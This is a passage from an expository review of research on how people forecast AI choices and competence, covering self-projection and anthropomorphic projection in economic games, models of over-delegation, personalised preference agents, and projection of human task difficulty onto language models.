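That was their best result. Accuracy in the nine problems ranged from 0.08, in the beauty contest, to 0.20. The researchers had committed to this formula in advance in a public plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). The plan also set a rule for dropping any problem in which people and the AI chose almost alike, but there were none.

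The formula overstates how well participants predicted GPT-4o's choice in the 100-token risk problem. GPT-4o wagered about 20 tokens fewer than people did, but participants predicted that it would wager 4 or 5 more. The formula still gives 0.15 because it uses absolute values, which ignore direction. Dividing the predicted departure from the human choice by the real one, keeping the signs, gives 4.49/(−20.22), or −0.22. In the other eight problems, the prediction lay between the human choice and the AI's, so the two calculations agree.

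Even an accuracy of 0.20 may not reflect any insight into AI. In September 2025 He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people instead of the AI's. In the 100-token sharing game, these participants gave 20.13 on average and predicted that others would give 23.93, which is 3.80 too many. The first group's prediction for the AI was only slightly further from actual human giving, at 4.41 above it. So most of the apparent insight in this game could come from people generally expecting others to be a little more generous than they are. The delay question is better evidence of insight, because the first group expected somewhat more patience from the AI than the second group expected from people. The comparison between the groups is rough, because the second group was older and gave less.

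### Expecting an agent to choose as oneself would

Participants' predictions differed a good deal, which the averages don't show, and much of the difference followed their own choices. The researchers measured this by estimating how much a participant's prediction rose with each extra token the participant had chosen. This slope is their estimate of ρ. GPT-4o had no information about individual participants, so its average answer was the same for all of them, and a fully informed group would have had a slope of zero.

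The slopes ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the sharing game with doubled gifts. In the plain 100-token game, the slope was 0.35. According to the fitted line, a participant who gave nothing expected the AI to give about 22 tokens, and one who gave half expected about 40, while GPT-4o actually gave 49. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate for the AI about 15 percentage points higher than defectors did.

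Participants had answered the same questions only minutes earlier, so they might have just repeated their own answers as predictions. To check this, He and colleagues included a 200-token sharing game in the prediction part only. Participants who had been generous in the earlier sharing games again expected the AI to be generous. Their gifts in the plain 100-token game accounted for 18% of the variation in these predictions, whereas their wagers in the two risk problems accounted for 4% and 1%. People seem to have attributed a trait such as their own generosity to the AI, rather than just recalling a number.

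Participants' guesses leaned towards their own choice and, beyond that, towards the human average, with little weight on the AI's true choice. The guesses were not just a mixture of the participant's own choice and the AI's. In such a mixture, *r* and ρ would add up to 1, because any weight a person did not put on their own choice would go to the AI's. The actual sums were between 0.28 and 0.60.

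The three-factor theory would predict both tendencies, since knowledge of oneself would produce self-projection and knowledge of humans in general would produce anthropomorphic projection. Kevin He and his colleagues suggest that people may believe AI models are designed to behave like humans, or may fall back on a simple default because predicting an AI is hard. Kevin He also told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that the marketing and design of AI products may play a part. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

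The September experiment shows that people project their own choices onto other people as well as onto AI. On average, the slopes for predictions about AI were 0.87 times those for predictions about other people, with ratios between 0.63 and 1.24 in individual problems. Participants may have thought of the AI as a kind of person, or they may start from their own choice whenever they predict what an unfamiliar decision-maker will do.

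Using one's own choice to predict other people's is fairly sensible, since someone who knows nothing else about strangers can treat that choice as one clue to what humans do. The second group's average predictions about people were quite accurate. In the plain 100-token game they were off by about 4 tokens, compared with 17 when participants applied the same method to GPT-4o.

Experience with AI did not clearly help people predict GPT-4o's choices. People who used generative AI at least two days a week, or who had a paid subscription, projected their own choices onto the model about as much as other participants did. Those who had tried a text-based chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. None of these groups made more accurate predictions than other participants. This may be because everyday uses of a chatbot, such as drafting emails, don't show people how much it would give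 to a stranger.

Participants also said whether they thought AI makes decisions similar to those of humans. Those who agreed made errors about 8% smaller than other participants' and did not project their own choices onto the AI significantly more. These results don't fit the view that anthropomorphism is simply a false belief that makes predictions worse. A person's opinion about what AI is like therefore seems a poor guide to how they will forecast its behaviour.

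### Four models and four different answers

All of these accuracy figures depend on GPT-4o's choices, and other models chose very differently. He et al. put the same questions to three other models. In the plain 100-token game, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash about half the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never.

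The participants' forecast of 31.68 tokens was almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini, with an accuracy of 0.94. For these three models, average predictions were closer to the AI's choice than to the human choice in five of 27 comparisons, all involving the two smaller models. No single forecast could have been accurate for all four models, so a guess near the human average is arguably a reasonable hedge for someone who does not know which model they are predicting. Anthropomorphic projection therefore depends partly on which model a user faces, and it could shrink if later models choose more as people expect.

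Self-projection depends less on which model is used. If a generous user and a selfish user each expect the same model, given the same instructions, to choose as they would, at least one of them is wrong, however the model behaves. He and colleagues regard this as their main contribution because they expect it to hold for models after GPT-4o.

The way the researchers questioned GPT-4o also limits how far their results apply to agents. They told it to answer with only a number, which let them calculate its average choice from the probabilities it assigned to each possible first piece of text. GPT-4o therefore had no chance to reason before answering. Today's agents usually reason before they act, and they may know a lot about their user. Newer models may handle risk quite differently. The problems were also artificial, with a few cents at stake.

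### How a better AI can leave its user worse off

A wrong forecast does harm only if somebody acts on it. Participants in the experiment did not delegate anything, so He and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what people with these beliefs would do if they could delegate.

Suppose someone receives a request to donate to a charity. She knows roughly how effective charities are in general, but she would have to study this one's accounts and record to learn whether it is better or worse than most. She can give her usual amount, investigate and then give the right amount, or let an AI decide. In the model, the loss from giving a wrong amount is the square of its distance from the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Investigating takes effort, *c*, but delegating does not.

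Assume for now that everyone wants the same thing, so that only anthropomorphic projection matters. If the AI's choice is always off by *b*, the true loss from delegating is *b*². But the user foresees only a share *r* of that error, so she expects to lose (*rb*)². With *r* = 0.2, close to the best value in the experiment, she expects 1/25 of the true loss. She therefore over-delegates, letting the AI choose in some cases where investigating, or just giving her usual amount, would serve her better.

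Improving the AI leads to a stranger result. Suppose the average loss from giving the usual amount is 100, and that one AI is always off by 60 while a better one is always off by 20.

| | AI off by 60 | AI off by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the user expects from delegating | (0.2 × 60)² = 144 | (0.2 × 20)² = 16 |
| True loss from delegating | 3,600 | 400 |
| Loss from the usual amount | 100 | 100 |
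| What she does if investigating costs 150 | Gives the usual amount and loses 100 | Delegates and loses 400 |
| What she does if investigating costs 50 | Investigates and loses 50 | Delegates and loses 400 |

The second AI is far better than the first, yet it leaves her worse off. The first was so bad that she didn't delegate to it, even though she overrated it. The second seems good enough that she does delegate, but its error is four times that of her usual amount. With these numbers, delegating beats the usual amount only when the AI is off by less than 10, but she delegates whenever it is off by less than 50. Reducing an AI's error from 60 to anything between 10 and 50 therefore leaves her worse off.

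A user with correct beliefs would use neither AI in this example, so the improvement would not affect her. He et al. point out that the improvement also cannot harm someone who follows a fixed rule about when to delegate, even a foolish one, because a better AI only makes that person's losses smaller. The harm comes from users delegating more in response to the improvement.

Self-projection leads to over-delegation by another route. Suppose the AI does exactly what suits the average person, and the donor's tastes differ from the average by a distance *d*. Her actual loss from delegating is *d*², but she expects the AI to share part of her tastes, so she anticipates a loss of only ((1 − ρ)*d*)². Take ρ = 0.4, a typical value in the experiment, and suppose again that she loses 100 by giving her usual amount. A donor at a distance of 15 expects to lose 81 by delegating. If investigating is not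 worthwhile, she delegates and loses 225. A donor at a distance of 20 expects to lose 144 by delegating, so she gives her usual amount and loses 100. The donor with the more unusual tastes loses less because she correctly expects delegating to be worse than giving her usual amount.

These results depend on the model's assumptions that the user decides once, hands over the whole decision and never reviews the outcome. A real donor who saw a strange amount leave her account would probably complain, and might not delegate again.

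Other experiments do link belief to delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could delegate decisions about grammar, travel and the content of images to an AI, and were more likely to do so the more strongly they believed it would be correct. The link was weakest for images, where people already delegated a great deal. However, these beliefs were about whether the AI would get an answer right, not whether it would share the user's tastes.

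### Do people expect more reason and cooperation from AI?

Participants in He and colleagues' research expected an AI to choose much as people do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In April 2024 they had 72 university students play the beauty contest game in groups of three for a £3 prize, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

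The best number in this game depends on what a player expects from the others. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of about 50 and picks something near 33. If she thinks they will reason the same way, she picks 22. Repeating this reasoning leads towards zero, the game's Nash equilibrium. If everyone picks zero, nobody can gain by switching alone. A lower number therefore suggests that a player expects more reasoning from her opponents.

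The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against the language models. The number who picked zero rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%). Six of the eleven said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by picking zero, so that everyone would share the prize. This reason is odd because the prize is the same size however many people share it.

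Both models had picked 50. Claude's stated reason was a balance between guessing too high and too low, and ChatGPT's was the "centipede game", which is a different game. The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong, but the mistake did not hurt them, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who pick 50.

The evidence for a general shift in expectations is fairly thin. Half of the students chose lower numbers against the models, but more than a third chose higher ones. Without the choices of zero, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models. The students always played against people first, so they may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this effect was likely to be strongest, the difference between the averages was no longer statistically significant.

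Still, the two experiments' results conflict on the beauty contest. In the study by He and colleagues, the first group predicted an average of 48.57 for the AI, and the second group predicted 48.54 for other people. These averages don't suggest that Americans on Prolific expected a chatbot to reason better than other people.

Part of the conflict may arise because people expect an AI to reason as they do. The Americans picked about 50 themselves, which suggests that many had not seen that lower numbers are better and so had no reason to expect an AI to choose them. The students came mostly from quantitative subjects. Those who had reasoned well in a simpler two-player version were more likely than the rest to pick zero against the models, although with so few people this could be chance. They may have expected the models to reason as well as they did, but doubted that their fellow students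 would.

The settings differed too. The students played against both kinds of opponent, which invites a comparison, and their instructions described the chatbots as "advanced". He and colleagues' participants each predicted only one kind of player. Barak and Costa-Gomes also inferred expectations from the numbers the students picked, rather than asking them to forecast the models' picks. It seems likely that most people start from human behaviour and that a minority adjust towards perfect logic when something prompts them to think of AI as different.

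The evidence that people expect AI to be more cooperative is weaker still. In the prisoner's dilemma, He and colleagues' participants predicted that the AI would cooperate 51% of the time, while the second group predicted 56% for other people. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. They may have expected worse treatment or felt less obliged to be decent.

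Judging what an AI should do is different from predicting what it will do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to judge eleven ways of splitting £10, chosen either by a person or by a language model to which that person had delegated the decision. Participants rated the same split most appropriate in both cases, but judged the model's offers more harshly overall. A user may therefore hold an agent to human standards of fairness, or stricter ones, without predicting that it will meet them.

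*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people in economic games, reports that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than humans. The students' guess was therefore wrong about two early models but in line with a broader pattern. However, these tendencies often conflict. In a sharing game, the equilibrium is to give nothing, while fairness suggests giving half. GPT-4o behaved fairly in the sharing games and close to the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so a user who expected every model to be rational and cooperative would still have to know in advance which tendency applied.

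### Whether personalised agents solve the problem

If people expect an agent to share their tastes, developers could try to build agents that do. An agent might learn a user's tastes from their past choices or from a written description of what they want. In He and colleagues' model, this would reduce the distance between the user and the AI, and so reduce the loss from delegating.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measured how much such information helps. In early 2026, 267 US adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to build two agents for each participant, giving one the participant's past choices and the other the written instructions. Both agents then tried to match the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

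An agent with no information about the participant matched 65% of the new choices. Written instructions raised this to 71%, and past choices to 74%. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the instructions. When Claude wrote the description instead, using the participant's past choices, the agent matched 73%, so part of the problem was that people struggled to put their preferences into words. A standard economic model fitted to each person's choices matched 75%. Much of the remaining mismatch may therefore come from people choosing inconsistently, which no agent could fix.

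Participants were poor at judging their own agents. When Ellis and Huang asked them which of their two agents should act for them, 82% picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their beliefs did guide their delegation. But among those for whom one agent really was better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

Personalisation may also make users more confident than the improvement warrants. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped to build agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. They first answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned their answers into a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios. When an answer was clearly wrong,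 they explained why, and the system updated the description and tried again.

Ten of the 12 participants later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Participants and their agents then answered a new set of scenarios separately, and Fell compared the answers. They matched almost completely for some people and hardly at all for others. Agreement was highest where most people held the same view anyway, so the personal description mattered least.

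The mismatches followed a pattern. The agents always took a side, often strongly, even though people sometimes had no preference. When Fell asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. One proposal was to slow down the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed outright about it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about benefits to the grid. No participant could have noticed these patterns, because each saw only one agent.

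Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had tested their agents only briefly, and the tests usually ended well because the agent got another try. Participants may also have taken general statements for personal ones, as readers of horoscopes do, or been fond of something they had helped to make. Sometimes their own views shifted towards the agent's. One participant thought it would be good if a cheaper tariff discouraged people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it can be for struggling households to change their habits, and the participant decided that it had captured the view "very, very cleverly".

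The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that taking part caused the overtrust. People might have been just as pleased with an agent somebody else had set up. Fell also warns against treating the later answers as what participants truly wanted, because few people have settled views on energy tariffs and their answers may change from week to week.

In He and colleagues' model, however, a real improvement could backfire. Suppose personalisation reduces the distance between the donor's tastes and the agent's choice from 20 to 15, while she still projects her tastes onto it with ρ = 0.4. Her true loss from delegating falls from 400 to 225, but the loss she expects falls from 144 to 81, which is below the 100 she loses by giving her usual amount. She therefore starts delegating and is worse off. If helping to build the agent also raises ρ, as Fell's findings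 suggest it might, she would start delegating at an even greater distance. Delegating is better than giving her usual amount only if the agent's choice is within 10 of her tastes.

At the outset, all of Fell's participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission, at least until it had earned more independence. This is a sensible safeguard, but many of them liked the idea of an agent because they found energy tariffs tedious, and people who are glad to be rid of a chore may not check the advice closely.

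## How people predict where an agent will succeed or fail

A user who asks an agent to total a month's expenses or find a bug in some code needs to know only whether it will get the job right. Hardly anyone tests an agent on every job beforehand. Instead, people see it do a few things well or badly and infer what else it can do. They have had long practice at making such inferences about one another.

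### Easy mistakes and hard successes

An employer will worry more if a new bookkeeper gets a simple sum wrong than if she gets a difficult tax question wrong, because good bookkeepers sometimes make mistakes on tax questions but very rarely on simple sums. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the reasoning behind this the ability model. It assumes that within a field each person has a single level of ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. It also assumes that more able people do better on every task and that everyone does better on easier tasks. Failing an easy task is then a stronger sign of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task is a stronger sign of high ability than passing an easy one.

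School examiners use the same idea to mark standardised tests. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should change the employer's mind. Suppose she starts by thinking the bookkeeper is equally likely to have high or low ability. Able bookkeepers get 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right, while less able bookkeepers get 60% and 20% right. The new probability of high ability is the chance of the result under high ability, divided by the sum of its chances under high and low ability. Able bookkeepers fail 5% of easy tasks and less able ones fail 40%, so after one failure on an easy task, the probability of high ability is 5/(5 + 40), or 11%.

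| What the employer sees | Chance if ability is high | Chance if ability is low | Belief in high ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Failure on a hard task | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| Success on an easy task | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Success on a hard task | 70% | 20% | 78% |

Her forecasts for other tasks change as well. At the start she gave the bookkeeper a 45% chance of getting the next hard task right. She lowers this to 26% after the bookkeeper fails an easy task, and to 34% after the bookkeeper fails a hard one.

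This works for bookkeepers because what is hard for one is usually hard for the others. Suppose instead that a good AI gets 90% of tasks right and a poor one 60%, regardless of how hard the tasks are for people. An employer who is 50% confident that an AI is good should then drop to 20% after any failure. If she used the table above, she would drop to 11% after a failure on an easy task and to 27% after a failure on a hard one. She would also keep expecting the AI to do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, when it does equally well on both.

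Projection of human difficulty means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI is

λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × the AI's own difficulty

where λ (lambda) runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. They derive this formula by supposing that people have only vague information about what an AI finds hard, and fill the gap with what they know about humans. Self-projection, where people expect an AI to choose as they would, may have a similar origin.

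### Forecasting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was known. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. An average of about 40 adults on Prolific attempted each problem, and the share who got it wrong was the measure of its difficulty for people.

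The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while people solved 67%. Its results did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. It got roughly a fifth of them wrong whether nearly everyone or hardly anyone could solve them, and none of the human test-takers showed this pattern.

In December 2023, 911 new participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant first tried to solve ten problems, then gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. They earned a few cents for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions did not mention difficulty.

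Participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell steeply as problems got harder for people. The slope was −0.32, so the average forecast was 3.2 percentage points lower when ten more people in every hundred failed a problem. For human test-takers the slope was −0.65. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

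Participants' average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its true score, but they could barely predict which problems it would get wrong. Their forecasts explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while forecasts of people's results explained 39%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the human figure is based on the share of people who solved each problem, which is easier to predict than whether a single answer is right or wrong.

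The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the one for people, possibly because many participants pictured ChatGPT as somebody very good at mathematics, who still finds hard problems harder than easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope, −0.35, in predictions about people by the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers. The shallower slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

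In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one more problem, either very easy or very hard for people, and then revised a forecast about a different problem. Their revisions fit the ability model. According to the fitted line, a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised the forecast about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. The pattern was weaker for failures, where failing an easy problem lowered forecasts about 5 points more than failing a hard one. In a later field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, parents reacted similarly to a parenting chatbot's odder mistakes.

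How badly projection misleads people depends on the model. The generosity forecasts, for example, happened to fit GPT-4o-mini. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to GPT-4, which solved nearly all of them, and to Google's Bard. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that participants had expected of ChatGPT. Their forecasts would still have been too high for Bard at every level of difficulty.

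Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. Someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting point, and they at least have a sense of how hard tasks are for people. A user who assumed nothing and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the wrong predictions that projection can cause, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

### All-or-nothing delegation

One would expect experience to correct a wrong forecast. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that it may not do so if people keep interpreting what they see through the ability model. Their second experiment used two sets of problems, called blue and green, with these success rates:

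| | Blue problems (easy for people) | Green problems (hard for people) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best policy is to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. Suppose a manager starts with this policy but assumes that the AI finds the same problems hard as people do. She sees it solve 66% of the green problems, which defeat most people, and concludes that it is much more capable than people. In the Rasch model, an AI of that ability would solve 96% of the blue problems, so she gives it those too.

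She now sees the AI solve 66% of both the easy blue problems and the hard green ones. No single level of ability would produce equal results on both, but she doesn't consider any other explanation, so she settles on the level that fits best. In the Rasch model, that level implies success rates of 90% on blue problems and 42% on green ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

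Economists call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The manager's decision is the best one given her belief, and of the beliefs she considers possible, hers best fits the results of that decision. With full projection, using the AI for only one kind of problem is never an equilibrium, because any result good enough to justify using it there seems to her to justify using it everywhere. Not using the AI at all is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never tries it sees no results that could change her mind.

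Full projection can also make her reject a useful AI. If an AI solved 90% of blue problems and 5% of green ones, the single ability level that best fit those results would be lower than people's. She would then stop using it entirely, even though it does better than people on blue problems. Dreyfuss and Raux's model therefore predicts that, as AI improves, people will adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

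In an August 2024 experiment, participants chose 60 times, 30 for each colour of problem, whether to give a problem to a random person or to the AI. After each choice they saw whether their pick had solved it, and earned three cents if it had. Finally, they decided, for larger stakes, who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to the other 58 as a "black box", with instructions that avoided any human reference, and expected people to project less onto it. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to split the problems by colour, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

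Most people in both groups therefore settled on the split that full projection rules out. The theory describes either a minority of people or a tendency that competes with what they learn from feedback. The mistake also made little difference, since giving Morgan all 20 final problems would solve about 13 of them on average, and the best split would solve about 14.

In an earlier and larger sample, with 150 and 159 participants, the black-box group also chose full adoption less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so for the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The finding that a plainer presentation leads to better decisions is therefore based on 117 people.

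Projection may not fully explain the difference. By the end of the 60 choices, the Morgan group expected the AI to solve 71% of blue problems and 70% of green ones, so on average they no longer expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. They also expected people to solve only 72% of the blue problems, instead of 78%. A participant who believed the AI and people were about equally good at blue problems might as well give every problem to the AI.

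Another result does fit projection. In the larger sample, participants who expected more of the AI on blue problems also tended to expect more of it on green ones, and this link was stronger for Morgan than for the black box. But calling something a black box may lead people to expect surprises, and that group started with lower expectations. The gap in full adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this difference, but the experiment cannot show whether the name, the logo or the wording caused the gap.

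### When a more capable model gets harder questions

People use the same chatbot for law, recipes and travel as well as school mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across fields. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule by which a person predicts how a model will answer one question from what they have seen it get right or wrong on others.

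Participants in one study first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects including chemistry, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

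The responses were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict which pairs would change people's estimates and scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60.

BERT's predictions for new pairs of questions resemble the ability model. BERT predicts a 46% chance that someone revises an estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to change their view of how a model will do on advanced chemistry if it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to lower their expectations if it gets that question wrong.

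Such generalisations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. The user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it the ten arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. The user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with the weaker model.

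Researchers tested eight real models for this effect. They scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, whether the model was right or wrong. They gave wrong answers more weight to represent more cautious users. With equal weights, a user relies on a model when its chance of being right seems better than 50%. With the heaviest weight, the user requires 99%.

| Model | Score for a user who requires 50% | Score for a user who requires 99% |
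|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the less cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence. Llama 2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, and it tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

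The calculus example shows that a more capable model can serve its users worse, but the reversal in the table is weak evidence that GPT-4 did. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column is 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the forecasts came from BERT's imitation of people. The score also puts so much weight on errors that it measures almost entirely how doubtful people would have been about the questions each model got wrong. They would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly. Making fewer errors hardly improves GPT-4's score, though a cautious user would surely care about that.

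### Whether newer models fail where people do

ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2022 or 2023, and the particular gaps found in them are now out of date. Researchers still describe AI as "jagged". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses the term for systems that answer one question well and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Gans stresses that users cannot see the weak spots in advance. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

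The causes of such weak spots are hard to trace in a large model. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines a small network trained to predict the next board in a series, which required calculating sums from the current board. The network learned to calculate these sums only unevenly, which explained some of its failures. A person would normally learn to add first. If large models also pick up basic skills as a by-product of learning harder ones, their failures need not follow the order in which people learn skills, but a small network is weak evidence that they do.

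*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of human and AI difficulty. The researchers estimated how difficult each question was for AI by applying the Rasch model to the published results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, treating the language models as students. They then compared these estimates with indicators of human difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but in some other sets, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for AI.

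These indicators only roughly measure how hard a question is for people, because Kordi and colleagues had no data on what share of people got each question wrong. A long question, for example, may be easy for everyone. The models were also mostly older ones that anyone can download. But the difficulty scores held up for newer models that were not used to calculate them, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Experience with one AI may therefore be a better guide to the next one than experience with people is.

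Other comparisons find a closer link between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. In *RIDE* (2025), models did worse on competition mathematics problems that people rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.52. Studies reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

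How hard people find a task sometimes does not predict how well an AI system will do it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines results on AI systems that mark pupils' short written answers, and finds that disagreement among human markers did not predict how well the systems did. Human markers disagree when a question or marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas the AI systems often failed because of children's spelling or small changes in the systems' instructions. The paper warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

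The most recent evidence comes from *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026), which tested 27 versions of language models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and collected three people's answers to each puzzle. A puzzle has three clues that point to the same word. In one, the clues describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession, and the answer is "advocaat". People solved 54% of the puzzles, GPT-4o from November 2024 solved 56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 solved 89% when allowed to reason at length.

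| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 31.8% | 72.5% |
| One | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| Two | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 78.1% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Sol, the newer model, has a success rate that varies less, but this doesn't necessarily mean that human difficulty matters less to it. A very able person would show the same pattern, because nobody can score above 100%. The Rasch model allows for this by comparing odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For both language models, the odds were between seven and eight times higher on puzzles that all three people solved than on puzzles that nobody solved. They were eight times higher for Sol with its reasoning switched off, and just under five times higher for Gemma 3 27B, the best of the downloadable models.

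In this test, the newer model, Sol, was more capable than GPT-4o, but its failures followed human difficulty about as closely. More than half of Sol's failures were on the 43 puzzles that all three people had failed to solve, compared with about a third of GPT-4o's. A user who relied on human difficulty would be right to worry most about those puzzles, but would greatly overestimate how often Sol failed on them, since it solved nearly three quarters. Three people per puzzle is a crude measure of difficulty, and word puzzles may not resemble the work that people give to agents.

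A blank answer is easier to recognise as a failure than a plausible wrong one, and Sol left fewer blanks than the best of the people who attempted all 200 puzzles. That person left 47 blank, more than half of their failures. In the run that van Noord and Voors checked by hand, they first marked 28 of Sol's answers wrong. Seven of these were empty because Sol had used up its allowance of text before reaching an answer. Most of the others looked plausible because they fitted one or two of the three clues.

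Dreyfuss and Raux quote a 2024 paper by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, who found that tasks that are simple for people were often hard for agents that operate a computer, and the reverse. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this finding is of little use for predicting where today's agents fail. Results on the puzzles and examination questions don't settle that question either, because an agent's job usually combines several kinds of task, and an agent that drafts an excellent contract but copies the wrong date into it has still failed.

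### One intelligence or many skills

The ability model allows for different abilities in different fields. People don't usually expect a good bookkeeper to be good at football, for example. A user could make the further mistake of assuming that an AI has one general ability, and so expect good travel advice from it because its grammar is good.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments that point to a "general intelligence bias". Participants saw AI agents as a single intelligence even when they had evidence to the contrary. The exception was when an AI showed weaknesses early on, which led people to underestimate it later. The paper also cites work in which people tended to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something. A user who thinks this way would be poorly prepared for a model that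 succeeds at a task four times in five.

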